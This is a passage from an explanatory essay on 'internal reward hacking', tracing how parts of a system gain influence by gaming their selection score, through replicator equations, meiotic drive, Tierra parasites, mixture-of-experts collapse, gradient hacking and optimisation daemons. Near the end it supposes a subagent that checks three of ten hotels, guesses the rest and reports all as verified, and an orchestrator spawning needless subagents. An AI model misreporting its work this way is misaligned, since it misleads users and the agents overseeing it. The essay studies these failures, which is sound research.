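All these markets assume that no part can alter the accounts, since a part that could write to its own account would have no need to trade. *Markets and Computation*, an early paper on the subject, relies on *encapsulation*, which prevents one program object from directly reading or changing the contents of another. Eurisko had no such barrier, so its rules could have altered the accounts of any market built inside it. The Cloudcast agents edit code as part of their job, so anyone using a market for such work would have to prevent the agents from changing the accounts or the program that calculates the reward.

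## How a gaming part multiplies and displaces the others

A part that games its score does little damage while it has little influence. The damage grows when the agent copies high-scoring parts, because every copy games the score too. A simple equation that biologists use for this kind of growth shows that a rare gaming part can take over quickly and that the harm it does won't slow it down.

### From one per cent to half the population

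Let p_i be part i's share of the population of parts, c_i its internal criterion, and c̄ the average criterion of the whole population. The *discrete replicator equation* gives the part's share in the next round:

p_i(t + 1) = p_i(t) × c_i / c̄(t).

Parts grow when they score above the average and shrink when they score below it. Suppose 1% of the parts are gaming parts, which each score 1.2 but contribute only 0.5 to the external goal. The other 99% are honest parts, which each score 1.0 and contribute 1.0.

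| Round | Share of gaming parts | Average score | Average contribution to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.002 | 0.995 |
| 10 | 6% | 1.012 | 0.971 |
| 20 | 28% | 1.056 | 0.860 |
| 25 | 49% | 1.098 | 0.755 |
| 40 | 94% | 1.187 | 0.532 |

After about 25 rounds, the gaming parts make up half the population and the agent's output has fallen from 0.995 to 0.75. The average score has risen throughout, so anyone watching only the scores would conclude that the agent was improving.

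The ratio of gaming to honest parts grows by a factor of 1.2 each round. It starts at 1 to 99, so it reaches 1 to 1 after ln 99 / ln 1.2 = 25.2 rounds. This growth doesn't depend on what the gaming parts contribute to the goal, so a gaming part that undid other parts' work would spread just as fast. If the gaming parts started out a hundred times rarer, the ratio would still reach 1 to 1 after only about 50 rounds.

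The honest parts lose half their share even though their own scores and contributions never change. This loss of influence to higher-scoring parts is *displacement*.

The example assumes that scores stay fixed, but some kinds of gaming depend on honest parts. Eurisko's rule H59 added its name to other rules' discoveries, so it would have gained nothing in a population made up only of its copies. Suppose a gaming part's score is 1.2 multiplied by the share of honest parts. The gaming parts' share then stops growing at one-sixth of the population, where they score 1.0, and the agent's output settles at about 0.92.

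### Three routes to a larger share

In the worked case, the agent copies a part because the part scores well. Low-effort methods spread this way among Smaldino and McElreath's simulated laboratories. So do overgeneral rules in classifier systems and variations on the richest agents in artificial markets. Such parts depend on their score to be copied, so a better criterion would stop them from spreading.

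A part can also get itself copied without scoring well. For example, an orchestrator, a language-model agent that divides a task among others, might create far more subagents than the task needs. This isn't internal reward hacking unless the agent treats the number of copies as a sign of worth. A limit would help more than a better criterion, as with Eurisko's self-triggering rules.

Finally, a part can spread by lowering its rivals' scores. In the replicator equation, how fast a part spreads depends only on the ratio of the scores, so a part that scores 1.0 and pushes every rival down to 0.83 spreads as fast as one that scores 1.2 against 1.0. If the agent judges parts relative to one another, lowering rivals' scores raises a part's own score and counts as internal reward hacking.

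### Selection among wholes and within them

If there are many agents rather than one, and the successful ones are kept or copied, then *outer selection* (selection among whole agents by their results) works against the gaming parts. For example, a programmer might run a thousand mail assistants and keep those that arrange the most meetings.

An equation that George Price published in 1970 separates the two effects. Let Z be the share of gaming parts in one agent, W the number of copies that the agent leaves, and ΔZ the change in Z inside the agent before it is copied. If z̄ and w̄ are the averages of Z and W across all the agents, then

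w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(W, Z) + E(W ΔZ).

The covariance measures selection among agents, and is negative if agents with more gaming parts leave fewer copies. The second term is the average change inside the agents, weighted by the number of copies each agent leaves. Gaming declines overall only when a negative covariance outweighs the second term.

Suppose the scores are as before, each agent leaves copies in proportion to its output at the start of the round, and 10% of all parts are gaming parts. The result after one round depends on how the gaming parts are distributed among the agents.

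| Where the gaming parts are | Effect of selection among agents (percentage points) | Effect of selection within agents (percentage points) | New share of gaming parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of every agent | 0 | +1.8 | 11.8% |
| 20% of every second agent | −0.5 | +1.5 | 10.9% |
| 40% of every fourth agent | −1.6 | +0.9 | 9.4% |
| 100% of every tenth agent | −4.7 | 0 | 5.3% |

If every agent has the same mixture, outer selection has nothing to choose between. Let F be the variance of Z among agents divided by z̄(1 − z̄). F is 0 if every agent has the same mixture and 1 if each agent is entirely honest or entirely gaming. If gaming parts have a scoring advantage of s, and an agent made up entirely of them loses a fraction b of its output, outer selection wins roughly when

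F > s / (s + b).

Here s is 0.2 and b is 0.5, so F must exceed about 0.29. F is 0.11 in the second row of the table and 0.33 in the third.

Outer selection also has to act often enough. If the agents in the third row went through ten rounds of internal selection before being compared, the affected agents would go from 40% gaming parts to 80%. The overall share of gaming parts would then rise from 10% to 13.4%, even if the comparison used the affected agents' reduced output at the end of those rounds.

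Chance sets another limit, because a small population cannot reliably select for small differences. *Fruit of Preterition*, an essay that applies evolutionary theory to agents and their subagents, gives a rough condition for a harmful part to persist. If the part gains an advantage s and costs its host r × s, it can spread when

1 / (number of parts) ≤ s ≤ 1 / (r × number of hosts).

With 10,000 parts, 100 hosts and r equal to 1, this covers advantages between 0.01% and 1%. Selection among the parts is precise enough to favour these advantages, but selection among the hosts is too noisy to remove them. The essay presents this as a toy model. It helps explain why small conflicts persist inside well-adapted organisms, but not why large ones would.

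### Meiotic drive in mice

Genes offer a test of these ideas, with an animal's reproductive success standing in for the external goal. In most animals, each of a parent's two versions of a chromosome has a 50% chance of reaching each offspring, so a gene can leave more copies only by helping its carriers reproduce. Zanders and Malik (2015), in *R2d2 and Hyperdrive Mechanisms (in Mouse Meiosis)*, quote the geneticist James Crow, who admired this system as a fair test of genes but warned that cheaters are good at finding its weak points. *Meiotic drive* is one such form of cheating, in which a stretch of DNA gets into more than half of the offspring.

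The best-studied example is the *t haplotype*, a variant of chromosome 17 in house mice. In one set of laboratory crosses in *Mate choice for genetic compatibility in the house mouse*, males with one normal chromosome and one t passed the t to 89.7% of 175 offspring. Females with one t passed it to 51.8% of 203 offspring, which is consistent with the 50% expected by chance.

The t gains its advantage by impairing sperm that don't carry it. A carrier male makes equal numbers of t sperm and normal sperm, but genes on the t disrupt the control of the tails in both. The t sperm have a protective version of one gene, which partly restores their swimming. According to *Bypassing Mendel's First Law*, the normal sperm move vigorously but make no forward progress.

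Many versions of the t kill any embryo that inherits two copies. A carrier female that mates only with a carrier male loses about 40% of her litter. In a simple model with random mating, the share of carriers nevertheless grows by a factor of about 1.4 per generation while the t is rare, because a carrier mother passes it on half the time and a carrier father 90% of the time. As carriers become common, more embryos inherit two copies and die, and the share of carriers stops growing at two-thirds. The model's formulas imply that about a fifth of all embryos then die.

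Wild populations have far fewer carriers than this. To find out why, Manser, Lindholm and colleagues (2011), in *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element*, studied mice living freely in a barn near Zurich. They proposed that females keep the t rarer by mating with several males. The t disables nearly half of a carrier male's sperm, which puts him at a disadvantage when his sperm compete with another male's. In their model, though, the lower sperm count alone reduced the number of carriers by only about 20%, even if every female mated with more than one male. To explain how rare carriers are, their remaining sperm also had to be of lower quality.

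In later laboratory tests, carrier males fathered only about 11% of the offspring when competing with a normal male. Manser, König and Lindholm (2020), in *Polyandry blocks gene drive in a wild house mouse population*, combined this figure with records of 682 litters from the barn and estimated that 61% of litters came from females that had mated with more than one male. Their model predicted that the t would eventually disappear if that rate was above 58%. Of 3,126 newborn mice, 11.8% were carriers, compared with the 66% expected if each female mated with one male, and the share was falling.

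The field data therefore support the idea that competition between males keeps the t's frequency down. It is less clear whether the t will die out, because the 58% threshold has an uncertainty range of 52% to 74%. Multiple mating may not have evolved as a defence, and the 2020 study found no sign that the t had caused females to mate with more males.

In terms of the Price equation, the t haplotype gains within each male but loses in competition among males. It might escape some of this competition if its carriers move elsewhere. Runge and Lindholm (2021), in *Experiments confirm a dispersive phenotype associated with a natural gene drive system*, found that carriers were more likely than other mice to leave their enclosure, but did not find that crowding increased the difference.

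Other organisms suppress drive from inside the genome. *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive* (Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues, 2026) describes a fruit fly gene called *Dox*, which disables sperm that carry a Y chromosome, so that more than 80% of a male's offspring are female. A second gene, which arose as a copy of *Dox*, produces small RNA molecules that silence the original and restore the balance of the sexes. Such suppressors seem to be rare in wild mice. But the known drivers may be a misleading sample, because biologists can easily miss a driver that is weak, suppressed or already universal.

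### Transposable elements and cancer

*Transposable elements* are stretches of DNA that can move or copy themselves to other places in the genome. Presgraves and colleagues contrast drivers, which disable or outcompete their rivals, with transposable elements, which make extra copies of themselves. According to the draft human genome published in 2001, about 45% of our DNA comes from transposable elements, including about a million copies of one family, called Alu.

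An organism uses resources to copy this DNA, and sometimes an element lands in a gene that the organism needs. In 1988 Haig Kazazian and colleagues examined 240 men with the bleeding disorder haemophilia A and found that in two of them, a newly inserted element had broken the gene for a clotting factor. Cells suppress transposable elements by attaching chemical marks that keep them inactive and using small RNAs to destroy the RNA made from them. Mutations have also left many copies unable to move. Most elements are parasites, according to Presgraves and colleagues, but hosts have put some to essential uses.

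In cancer, a line of the body's own cells keeps dividing when it should stop. Healthy cells divide in response to growth signals, but mutations can let a cancer cell produce those signals itself or ignore signals to stop. Thirty doublings turn one cell into about a billion, which is roughly a cubic centimetre of tumour. The International Agency for Research on Cancer estimates that cancer killed 9.7 million people in 2022.

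Bodies defend themselves against cancer in several ways. Damaged cells often destroy themselves, a process in which the gene TP53 plays a large part, and the immune system kills some abnormal cells. Elephants have about 20 copies of TP53, while people have one. Abegglen and colleagues estimated in 2015 that fewer than 5% of elephants die of cancer, compared with 11% to 25% of people.

The way bodies reproduce also helps. Each body grows from a single cell, so its cells start with almost no genetic differences for selection to act on, and a tumour normally dies with its host. Most inherited variation is therefore between bodies, where selection favours those that keep their cells under control. But dogs and Tasmanian devils have contagious cancers that spread as living cells and have long outlived the animals in which they began. Selection between bodies is also weak against tumours that appear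 in old age, after the host has finished reproducing.

### Parasites in Tierra

Parasites can appear in software without anybody writing one. Around 1990 the ecologist Tom Ray built Tierra, a simulated computer whose memory held small programs that copied themselves. He started it with one program of 80 instructions, which measured its own length, reserved free memory and ran a loop to copy itself there. Random mutations changed some copies. When memory filled up, the system deleted old programs, and it deleted them sooner if they had made many errors.

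Before long, a program of only 45 instructions appeared. It had lost the copying loop, but it could find and use a neighbouring program's loop to copy itself. Since it had fewer instructions to copy, it reproduced faster than its hosts. It did not damage their code, but its offspring took up memory that theirs could have used.

A parasite like this can't displace all its hosts, because it can't reproduce without them. Some hosts evolved resistance. Others took over a parasite's processor when the parasite tried to use their copying loop, and made it copy them instead. These hosts drove out the parasites and evolved into forms that could reproduce only in groups. Then a cheater 27 instructions long appeared and exploited the groups.

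Tierra's parasites are an example of parts that get themselves copied, but they are not a case of internal reward hacking, because Ray gave the programs no external goal. Selection in Tierra also produced defences without a designer, but these protected the programs' own reproduction and would not necessarily have protected a user's goal.

### Experts that never get trained

In a neural network, one part can displace another without either being copied. A *mixture-of-experts* network contains many subnetworks called *experts*. For each token (a word or part of a word), a small component called the *router* scores the experts and runs only those with the highest scores. This lets the network grow much larger without doing more computation per token.

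*Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) reported that the router tended to settle on the same few experts. The experts it favoured early received more training, which made them better and led the router to choose them even more often. Engineers call this *expert collapse*. The neglected experts take up memory but add almost nothing.

A neglected expert may also recover very slowly. In the continuous version of the replicator equation, a rare part with an advantage A grows at a rate of p(1 − p)A, where p is its share. Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026), in *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, analysed a simplified router with two experts. If p is the probability that the router gives to the better but neglected one, it grows at a rate of

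dp/dt = 2p²(1 − p)²A.

When p is small, the additional factor of p makes growth much slower.

| Starting probability | Time to reach 50%, replicator equation | Time to reach 50%, simplified router |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.6 | 54 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 506 |

These times assume that A is 1. Recovery can be faster with more than two experts. Xu and colleagues also prove that in a simplified model where the experts keep learning, no expert's probability falls permanently to zero. But it can stay close to zero for a long time, so training may end before it recovers.

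### Is collapse gaming or only displacement?

We can treat the router's score as an expert's internal criterion and the accuracy of the whole network's predictions as U. A favoured expert displaces its rivals through a head start, and it raises its score by learning to make better predictions. This also raises U, so it is not internal reward hacking by the working definition.

*When Are Experts Misrouted?* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces this fault to the prediction error, which depends only on the experts that ran. Training adjusts the router's scores for those experts according to whether their outputs helped, but provides no signal about what the others would have contributed to that token. Suppose two experts start out equally poor, and with equal training one would reach an accuracy of 80% and the other 90%. If the router happens to choose the first and keeps choosing it, the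 network will stay at 80%, and training will never reveal that the second would have done better.

A gaming expert would have to get the router to select it by some means other than helping with predictions. It could conceivably do so by changing the signals that a later router receives, but ordinary collapse does not require this, and the research on collapse described here does not report it. Collapse is therefore good evidence that a small early advantage can keep other parts from being used, but not that neural networks contain parts that game the selection criteria.

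### How recent models balance their experts

The traditional remedy is an additional penalty for uneven use, called an *auxiliary loss*. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) gives its usual form as

λ n Σ f_i P_i,

where n is the number of experts, f_i the fraction of tokens sent to expert i, P_i the average probability that the router gives it, and λ the strength of the penalty. With four experts, the penalty is λ if the router uses them equally and 4λ if it gives everything to one. A larger λ spreads the work more evenly but can make predictions worse, because it pushes tokens away from the experts that suit them. The penalty also affects what the router learns. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (2026) found that it made the router's internal descriptions of the experts much more alike.

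A newer method adds an adjustable *bias* to each expert's score when the router chooses which experts to use. After each batch of training data, the system lowers the bias of overused experts and raises that of underused ones. This changes which experts run without adding a penalty to the training objective. But *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's researchers found the bias insufficient by itself and got better results by adding a weak auxiliary loss.

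*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the same combination. Beam's developers also found that routing could become unstable late in training. They kept the bias adjustments at full size early on and then gradually reduced them to zero, which they say made routing much more stable. The older approach, the auxiliary loss, is still the dominant method for large models, according to *φ-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026).

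Among models released in 2025, Qwen3-235B-A22B uses eight of the 128 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer for each token, and Kimi K2 uses eight of 384. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026), a survey written with help from an AI coding tool, reports that Qwen3 balances its experts over a large combined batch. This lets experts specialise, because one short passage need not use them all equally.

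All these methods measure how much the network uses an expert, not how much the expert helps. A useless expert would have its bias raised until it received a normal share of the tokens. Balancing therefore prevents displacement but weakens the selection that rewards good parts. Individual tokens can also go to poorly suited experts even when every expert receives the same total.

Yoon and colleagues looked for such choices in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a smaller model that also picks eight of 128 experts. They took correct solutions to hard mathematics problems and, for each token, compared the router's choice in the last layer with 32 alternative sets of eight experts. On the tokens that were hardest for the alternatives, the router's choice was the best of the 33 only 0.8% of the time. The router's choice gave the correct next token an average probability of 40%, compared with 61% for the best set.

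The second comparison favors the alternatives, because the best of 33 sets chosen with hindsight will usually beat any single choice. The 0.8% is harder to dismiss, since chance would give 3%. But the router's choice was among the best ten 37% of the time, slightly more than the 30% expected by chance. The router seems to have had little information about which experts would help on these tokens. When the researchers retrained only the last router, using comparisons between alternative sets, the model's results on competition mathematics changed though the experts stayed the same. So at least some of the errors came from the choice of experts rather than the experts' abilities.

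## Whether trained neural networks contain parts that game their training

Designers decide how many experts a mixture-of-experts network has, and a router explicitly scores them. In most neural networks, nobody marks out the parts. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, the *parameters*, in small steps to reduce the *loss*, a measure of how wrong the network's outputs are. Some writers on AI safety have argued that this process can produce parts that nobody designed, and that a few of them might stay in the network by some means other than being useful.

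The argument needs five premises:

1. Training produces parts that are at least partly separable from the rest of the network.
2. Whether a part persists depends on something other than its contribution to the goal.
3. Some behaviour helps a part persist without increasing that contribution.
4. Training finds this behaviour.
5. Further training does not remove it.

In Eurisko or an artificial market, the second premise is true by design, because the program keeps a score or a sum of money for each part. A network's training algorithm usually keeps no such record, so the premise needs evidence, and some of the evidence is insufficient. If a part lowers the loss but fails to do what the designers wanted, the problem is in the loss or the training data, and a network with only one part would fail in the same way. The distinctive claim of internal reward hacking is that a part can keep its influence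 by doing something that does not lower the loss.

### Daemons, demons and forecasters

An early version of the argument appears in *Optimization daemons*, an article on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in AI safety. It proposes that strong optimisation can turn a system into an optimiser, or *daemon*. Its example is natural selection, which optimised DNA for copying itself and eventually produced human brains. Brains at first pursued goals that went along with reproduction, but after people began to share ideas, their abilities grew quickly and their goals no longer reliably tracked reproduction. The Alignment Forum's *mesa optimization* entry dates the article to about 2016 and gives "optimization daemon" as an earlier name for a mesa-optimiser, a trained model that itself searches for ways to meet an objective.

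Arbital lists four safeguards and recommends having at least one of them wherever an advanced AI optimises anything. The optimisation may be too weak to create a daemon, or the thing being optimised may be too simple to contain one. The AI may understand the problem well enough to avoid it, or it may create only subagents that share all its goals and safety properties. According to the article, optimisation seemed too weak in every system that existed at the time, and a design such as a three-layer network was probably too simple. Large language models now have dozens of layers, so neither of these two safeguards can be assumed to apply to them.

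But human brains spread because they helped people reproduce. The example shows that optimisation can create a new optimiser, not that a part can survive without helping. *Open question*, a short post about whether minimal circuits, the smallest ones that can do a given job, might contain daemons, doesn't show this either. It imagines searching for an algorithm that has made good predictions in the past. The search might find one that predicts well only because it has worked out that bad predictors don't survive. When conditions change, it may start to make predictions that serve its own ends, but until then it would have been selected for predicting accurately. The post leaves open whether the problem is real.

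Wentworth's *Demons in Imperfect Search* (2020) comes closer to the second premise. It describes a ball rolling down a hilly landscape, where lower ground stands for a lower loss. The ball responds only to the slope beneath it, so a small bump can keep it from reaching a steep drop. Some bumps happen to steer the ball towards places where they are taller, and these go on steering it. Where two bumps push in different directions, the more effective one determines the ball's path. Over time, this selection produces high walls that keep the ball on an almost level path without helping it descend.

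Wentworth gives three real cases. Early in the history of life, some chemicals changed how easily reactions took place in ways that produced more of themselves. Some genes, such as meiotic drivers, bias inheritance in their own favour. Managers may choose projects that make them look good, including projects that change how the company evaluates managers. In all three cases, the parts can alter the process that selects them. The cases do not show that parts of a neural network can do this, and Wentworth said he did not know what properties an environment needs before demons appear.

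A commenter on the Alignment Newsletter's summary of the post suggested that this is the familiar problem of *local minima*, hollows where a search gets stuck although lower ground exists elsewhere. Wentworth had partly answered this under his own post, where he wrote that a search can get stuck in a hollow without any competition, whereas demons arise because bumps compete to steer the ball. One reader offered Eurisko's rule H59 as an example but then doubted it, because a rule that added its name to other rules' work might have stayed at the top unchanged, with nothing to outcompete it. Another pointed out that a programmer can restart a search or return to a saved copy, which living things cannot do.

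Another reader turned the fable into a small program. Its search has 17 coordinates, x₀ to x₁₆, and tries to reduce

L = −x₀ + 0.0025 Σ x_j s_j(x),

where the sum runs over j from 1 to 16 and each s_j is a random pattern of waves. The first term favours steady movement along x₀. Each pattern grows stronger as the search moves further along that pattern's own coordinate, so a pattern that happens to push the search in that direction strengthens itself. If its slope against x₀ is 1, it can cancel the steady pull once x_j reaches 400.

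The program took 5,000 steps of roughly equal length, with some random noise. For about the first 2,500, x₀ rose steadily while the other coordinates wandered. Then a self-reinforcing combination of patterns took over, and after about step 4,000 the search was stuck. Its author called the model contrived, because the feedback was part of the loss from the start, and considered it little evidence of how common demons are. It is also unclear whether competition mattered, because another programmer got a similar result with a single pattern. The search may have got stuck on the first ridge it reached. In either case, the demon is a feature of the loss and not a part of a network.

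In Demski's story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), a forecasting machine contains internal forecasters that can gain by influencing the events they predict. Suppose each forecaster receives a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to what happened, and a shop has an even chance of closing this year. A forecaster that predicts a 50% chance of closure receives a penalty of 0.69. Another announces a 90% chance, frightened suppliers stop giving the shop credit, and the true chance rises to 90%. The second forecast is now accurate, and its average penalty is only 0.33.

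This kind of gaming is possible only if each forecaster is scored separately and a forecast can change the outcome. Both conditions could hold in a machine that runs an internal prediction market, but neither holds in ordinary training on a fixed set of examples.

### How gradient descent divides credit

*Gradient descent*, the standard method of training networks, changes each parameter θ_k according to

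θ_k ← θ_k − η ∂L/∂θ_k,

where L is the loss of the whole network and η sets the size of the step. The derivative measures how much L would change if θ_k rose slightly and every other parameter stayed the same. This is the main objection to the second premise. A part is a group of parameters, and the same L governs all of them, so no part receives a payment of its own.

Suppose a network multiplies the output of each of two parts, A and B, by a weight and adds the results. The right answer is always 1. Part A outputs 1, while part B outputs −0.5, which moves the total away from 1. Both weights start at 0.5, which gives an answer of 0.25. If the loss is the squared error and only the weights can change, gradient descent raises A's weight and lowers B's until the answer reaches 1, with A's weight at 1.1 and B's at 0.2.

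Part B has lost most of its influence because, unlike the idle part in the artificial market, it had no savings to draw on. It keeps some influence because A now compensates for it, which leaves no error for training to correct. Adding *weight decay*, a small penalty on the squared size of the weights, would move A's weight close to 0.8 and B's close to −0.4. The negative weight would reverse B's output, so B would help produce the right answer.

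A part that plans might deliberately behave in a way that steers its own training, which researchers call *gradient hacking*. One researcher, who had tried and failed to build toy examples by hand, argued in 2023 that this is extremely hard when the training data are fixed. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter at once, so a part can't shield any of its machinery that affects the output. The updates also don't depend on whether a part helped in the past or would help later, so it can't use either to keep its influence. If one part made another give wrong answers, the next update would weaken the first part's internal workings, its connections and the second part's dependence on it, all at once.

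He conceded that his failure might reflect a lack of ingenuity. In *Obstacles to Gradient Hacking*, members of the research group EleutherAI describe their own similar attempt to design an example by hand. They found no good example and no proof that none could exist.

The objection also helps explain why clear cases of internal reward hacking come from other kinds of search. A genetic algorithm keeps any change that helps on the whole, so a harmful part can survive alongside useful ones. Gradient descent computes the effect of each parameter separately and changes them all in the combination that lowers the loss fastest.

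This reasoning describes an idealised method, and real training software differs from it in several ways. It also assumes that the network's outputs do not affect what it learns from next. In reinforcement learning, however, the network's actions help determine its later training data. A part could gain influence by changing that data, as Demski's forecasters do, even though gradient descent still adjusts every parameter according to the total loss.

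### Features that starve other features

One part of a network can deprive other parts of training even without a separate reward. In classification, the usual loss on each example is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct answer. The push towards that answer is proportional to 1 − p, so it is fifty times weaker when p is 0.99 than when p is 0.5. Once a part that learns quickly gets most of the examples right, little signal remains to train the other parts.

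*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect *gradient starvation*. In the simplified network it analysed, the more common of two input features slowed the learning of the rarer one.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) offers an intuitive example. Suppose a network learns from a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move. It can get every move in the book right by following the arrows, and after that no error remains to teach it chess. The paper defines the effect through s_i, the strength of feature i in the training data, and z_j, how strongly the trained network responds to feature j. Feature i starves feature j if

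dz_j / d(s_i²) < 0,

which means that making i stronger reduces the network's response to j. The paper proves that the stronger of two overlapping features starves the weaker. But the proof covers only two classes and very wide networks, whose outputs are approximately a linear function of their parameters.

The researchers then tested the idea on images. In one experiment, they coloured handwritten digits red or green and trained a network to tell 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the images, so a digit's shape could predict its label at most 75% of the time. Colour matched the label for 80% to 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images.

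Another experiment trained a larger network on about 162,000 photographs to classify celebrities' hair as blond or dark. Only 1,387 of the photographs (0.85%) showed blond men.

The researchers also tried to remedy this by replacing weight decay with a penalty on large outputs. The penalty keeps the network from becoming too confident, which leaves some error from which it can learn other features.

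| Accuracy | Standard training | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, training images | 91.1% | 70.0% |
| Coloured digits, test images | 23.7% | 68.4% |
| Hair colour, all faces | 94.6% | 91.6% |
| Hair colour, worst group | 40.4% | 83.2% |

With the remedy, the first network still learned to use colour, but less confidently, so the digit's shape could outweigh the colour. The result is somewhat optimistic because the experimenters tuned every method they compared on the test images. For the faces, they used a variant of the remedy with four settings to tune.

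Neither experiment shows a part gaming its training. Colour was a better guide than shape in the training images, and the network learned to rely on it because this lowered the loss. The remedy reduced accuracy on the training images and, slightly, on faces as a whole. The failures came from a fault in the training data, which made an unreliable clue seem more reliable than it was.

A simpler experiment in the same paper isolates starvation better. A small network had to separate two curved groups of points, and it learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. The researchers then moved the points slightly, which opened a narrow gap between the groups along the horizontal axis. With this change, the network relied on the horizontal coordinate alone, and its boundary ran so close to some points that a small disturbance could cause a mistake. Longer training, weight decay and several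 other standard techniques did not restore the curved boundary.

A feature can keep another from developing simply by being easy to learn, much as the experts a router favours early in training leave others untrained. This displacement doesn't involve gaming, and it can even help the network. *Gradient Starvation* conjectures that when the strongest features remain reliable, the effect protects a network from learning accidental details of its training data.

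### Circuits that need smaller parameters

Parts of a network may also compete on efficiency. This is one explanation of *grokking*, in which a network gets its training examples right but fails on new ones until it has had much more training. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes grokking to competition between two kinds of *circuit*, an internal mechanism that turns inputs into answers. One kind memorises the training examples, and the other applies a general rule.

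They studied small transformers, the type of network behind language models, with a single layer. The main task was to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, which makes 12,769 possible questions. Earlier researchers had worked out how the general circuit does this. It represents numbers as rotations, like the hours on a clock face, and scores each possible answer c by a sum of terms of the form

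cos(ω(a + b − c)),

which are all at their maximum when c is correct. Nobody had worked out how the memorising circuit operates, so Varma and colleagues measured it as whatever remained after they had subtracted the general one. They warn that this tends to overstate the general circuit and understate the memorising one.

Both circuits can answer every training question, so accuracy on those questions can't decide between them. But the total loss includes weight decay:

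L = prediction loss + (α/2) ‖θ‖²,

where ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the parameters and α sets the strength of the penalty. A circuit is more *efficient* if it produces equally confident answers with smaller parameters. The general circuit needs no changes when the training set grows, while the memorising circuit has to store each new example. Above some critical number of examples, the general circuit is therefore more efficient.

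In a simulation, Varma and colleagues made the memorising circuit less efficient than the general one, so that it needed parameters twice as large for the same output, but let it learn faster. The memorising circuit dominated at first, but the general circuit began to grow significantly at about step 2,500 and then took over. The simulation's formulas imply that the loss is lowest when the general circuit is eight times as strong as the memorising one. When the researchers made the general circuit the less efficient one, it never grew.

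The theory also predicted that a network that had already learned the general rule would lose it if training continued on too few examples, because memorising would become the more efficient solution. As far as the researchers knew, nobody had reported this effect, which they called *ungrokking*. To test the prediction, they trained networks on all 12,769 questions and then continued training on random subsets of between 390 and 1,494, using seven subset sizes and ten runs for each. With the smallest subsets, accuracy on the other questions fell almost to zero while accuracy on the training questions stayed at 100%. Some runs with about 800 to 1,000 training questions ended with around 70% accuracy on the other questions.

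Changing the strength of weight decay made almost no difference to where the drop occurred. The theory had also predicted this, because weight decay penalizes both circuits' parameters at the same rate. Many of the other tasks tested, most of them arithmetic, also showed ungrokking.

Near the critical size, both circuits can influence the network's answers. Varma and colleagues trained 200 new networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 questions. At least six clearly ended with partial accuracy on new questions, including one at 83%. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for a long time before learning the rule completely.

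The objective and the shrunken data caused ungrokking. Further training replaced a circuit that gave right answers with one that did not, which resembles the failure the five premises describe. But weight decay is a term in the loss of the whole network, and on a few hundred questions memorising produces a lower total loss. Training therefore favoured the memorising circuit by the same measure it applied to the entire network.

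Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation is incomplete, because grokking sometimes happens without weight decay. They suspect that gradient descent has another tendency with a similar effect. They also came to see the idea of a single critical size as an oversimplification, because the size depends on which versions of the circuits training happens to find.

All these experiments date from 2023 or earlier and used networks that are tiny compared with current language models. A large model has many circuits for different things, such as spelling and arithmetic, and few of them would solve the whole task alone. Varma and colleagues expect circuits to differ in efficiency and speed of learning in large models too, but did not test this. In 2026 Yoon and colleagues studied a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose experts are parts that engineers designed. They found poor choices of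 experts, but did not find experts that won selection by unhelpful behaviour.

### A verdict on each premise

Good evidence shows that training small networks produces partly separable parts. Researchers can isolate the circuit that does modular addition and follow its growth. But they know the memorising circuit only as what is left after removing that one, and a large model may not divide into parts as clearly.

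The premise that a part's persistence depends on something other than its usefulness holds only in a weak sense. Parts that learn quickly or need small parameters have an advantage, but it comes from how they affect the total loss. The experiments on starvation and grokking give no example of a part that kept its influence through behaviour the loss did not favour. When the training data are fixed, the way gradient descent assigns credit is a good reason to doubt that such parts are common. The premise is more plausible in reinforcement learning, where a part might influence its own future training data.

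The forecasting story describes behaviour that would help a part persist without helping the goal, and the program with 17 coordinates contains something similar. Inside trained networks, the nearest examples are memorisation and reliance on colour. Both lowered the training loss, so they satisfy this premise only if the goal is performance on new cases.

Training clearly produces shortcuts of that kind, but we don't know whether it can produce a part that steers its own training. The failed attempts to design one by hand are only weak evidence that it can't, because training searches far more possibilities than a person can.

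Further training removes an unhelpful part in some cases but not in others. In grokking, continued training replaced memorisation with a general rule. *Visible loss landscape basins don't correspond to distinct algorithms* suggests that a better solution can take over late in training because gradient descent may improve two algorithms at once while only the worse one is noticeable. But longer training did not undo gradient starvation, and ungrokking destroyed a good circuit. Training can also leave a harmful part in place when the rest of the network compensates for it. Part B kept a weight of 0.2 for this reason.

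## Teams of language-model agents

The parts of a team of language-model agents are easy to see, whereas finding the parts of a trained network takes careful experiments. Each agent has its own instructions and reports its results in ordinary language. An orchestrator splits the user's task among the agents and combines their answers.

*From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) describes a typical arrangement for research questions. The main agent keeps track of the whole investigation and can search for information itself. It can also delegate by writing one or more briefs and starting a subagent for each. The subagents work in parallel, each in an isolated context, and each sends back a report.

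The isolation spares the main agent from reading everything the subagents read. But it also means the main agent has to judge a subagent by its report, unless it repeats some of the work. The internal criterion is then how good the report looks to another language model, while the external goal is a correct answer for the user.

Suppose a subagent has to find out which of ten hotels have step-free access. It looks up three, guesses the rest and reports on all ten as if it had checked them. A second subagent, assigned ten other hotels, also looks up three but says it has not checked the other seven. The first report looks more complete, so the orchestrator may well choose a hotel from it. If it does, the first subagent has gained influence over the answer to the user's detriment, which is internal reward hacking by the working definition. The subagent loses this influence when the task ends,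 unless the system records which subagents seemed useful or trains on the result.

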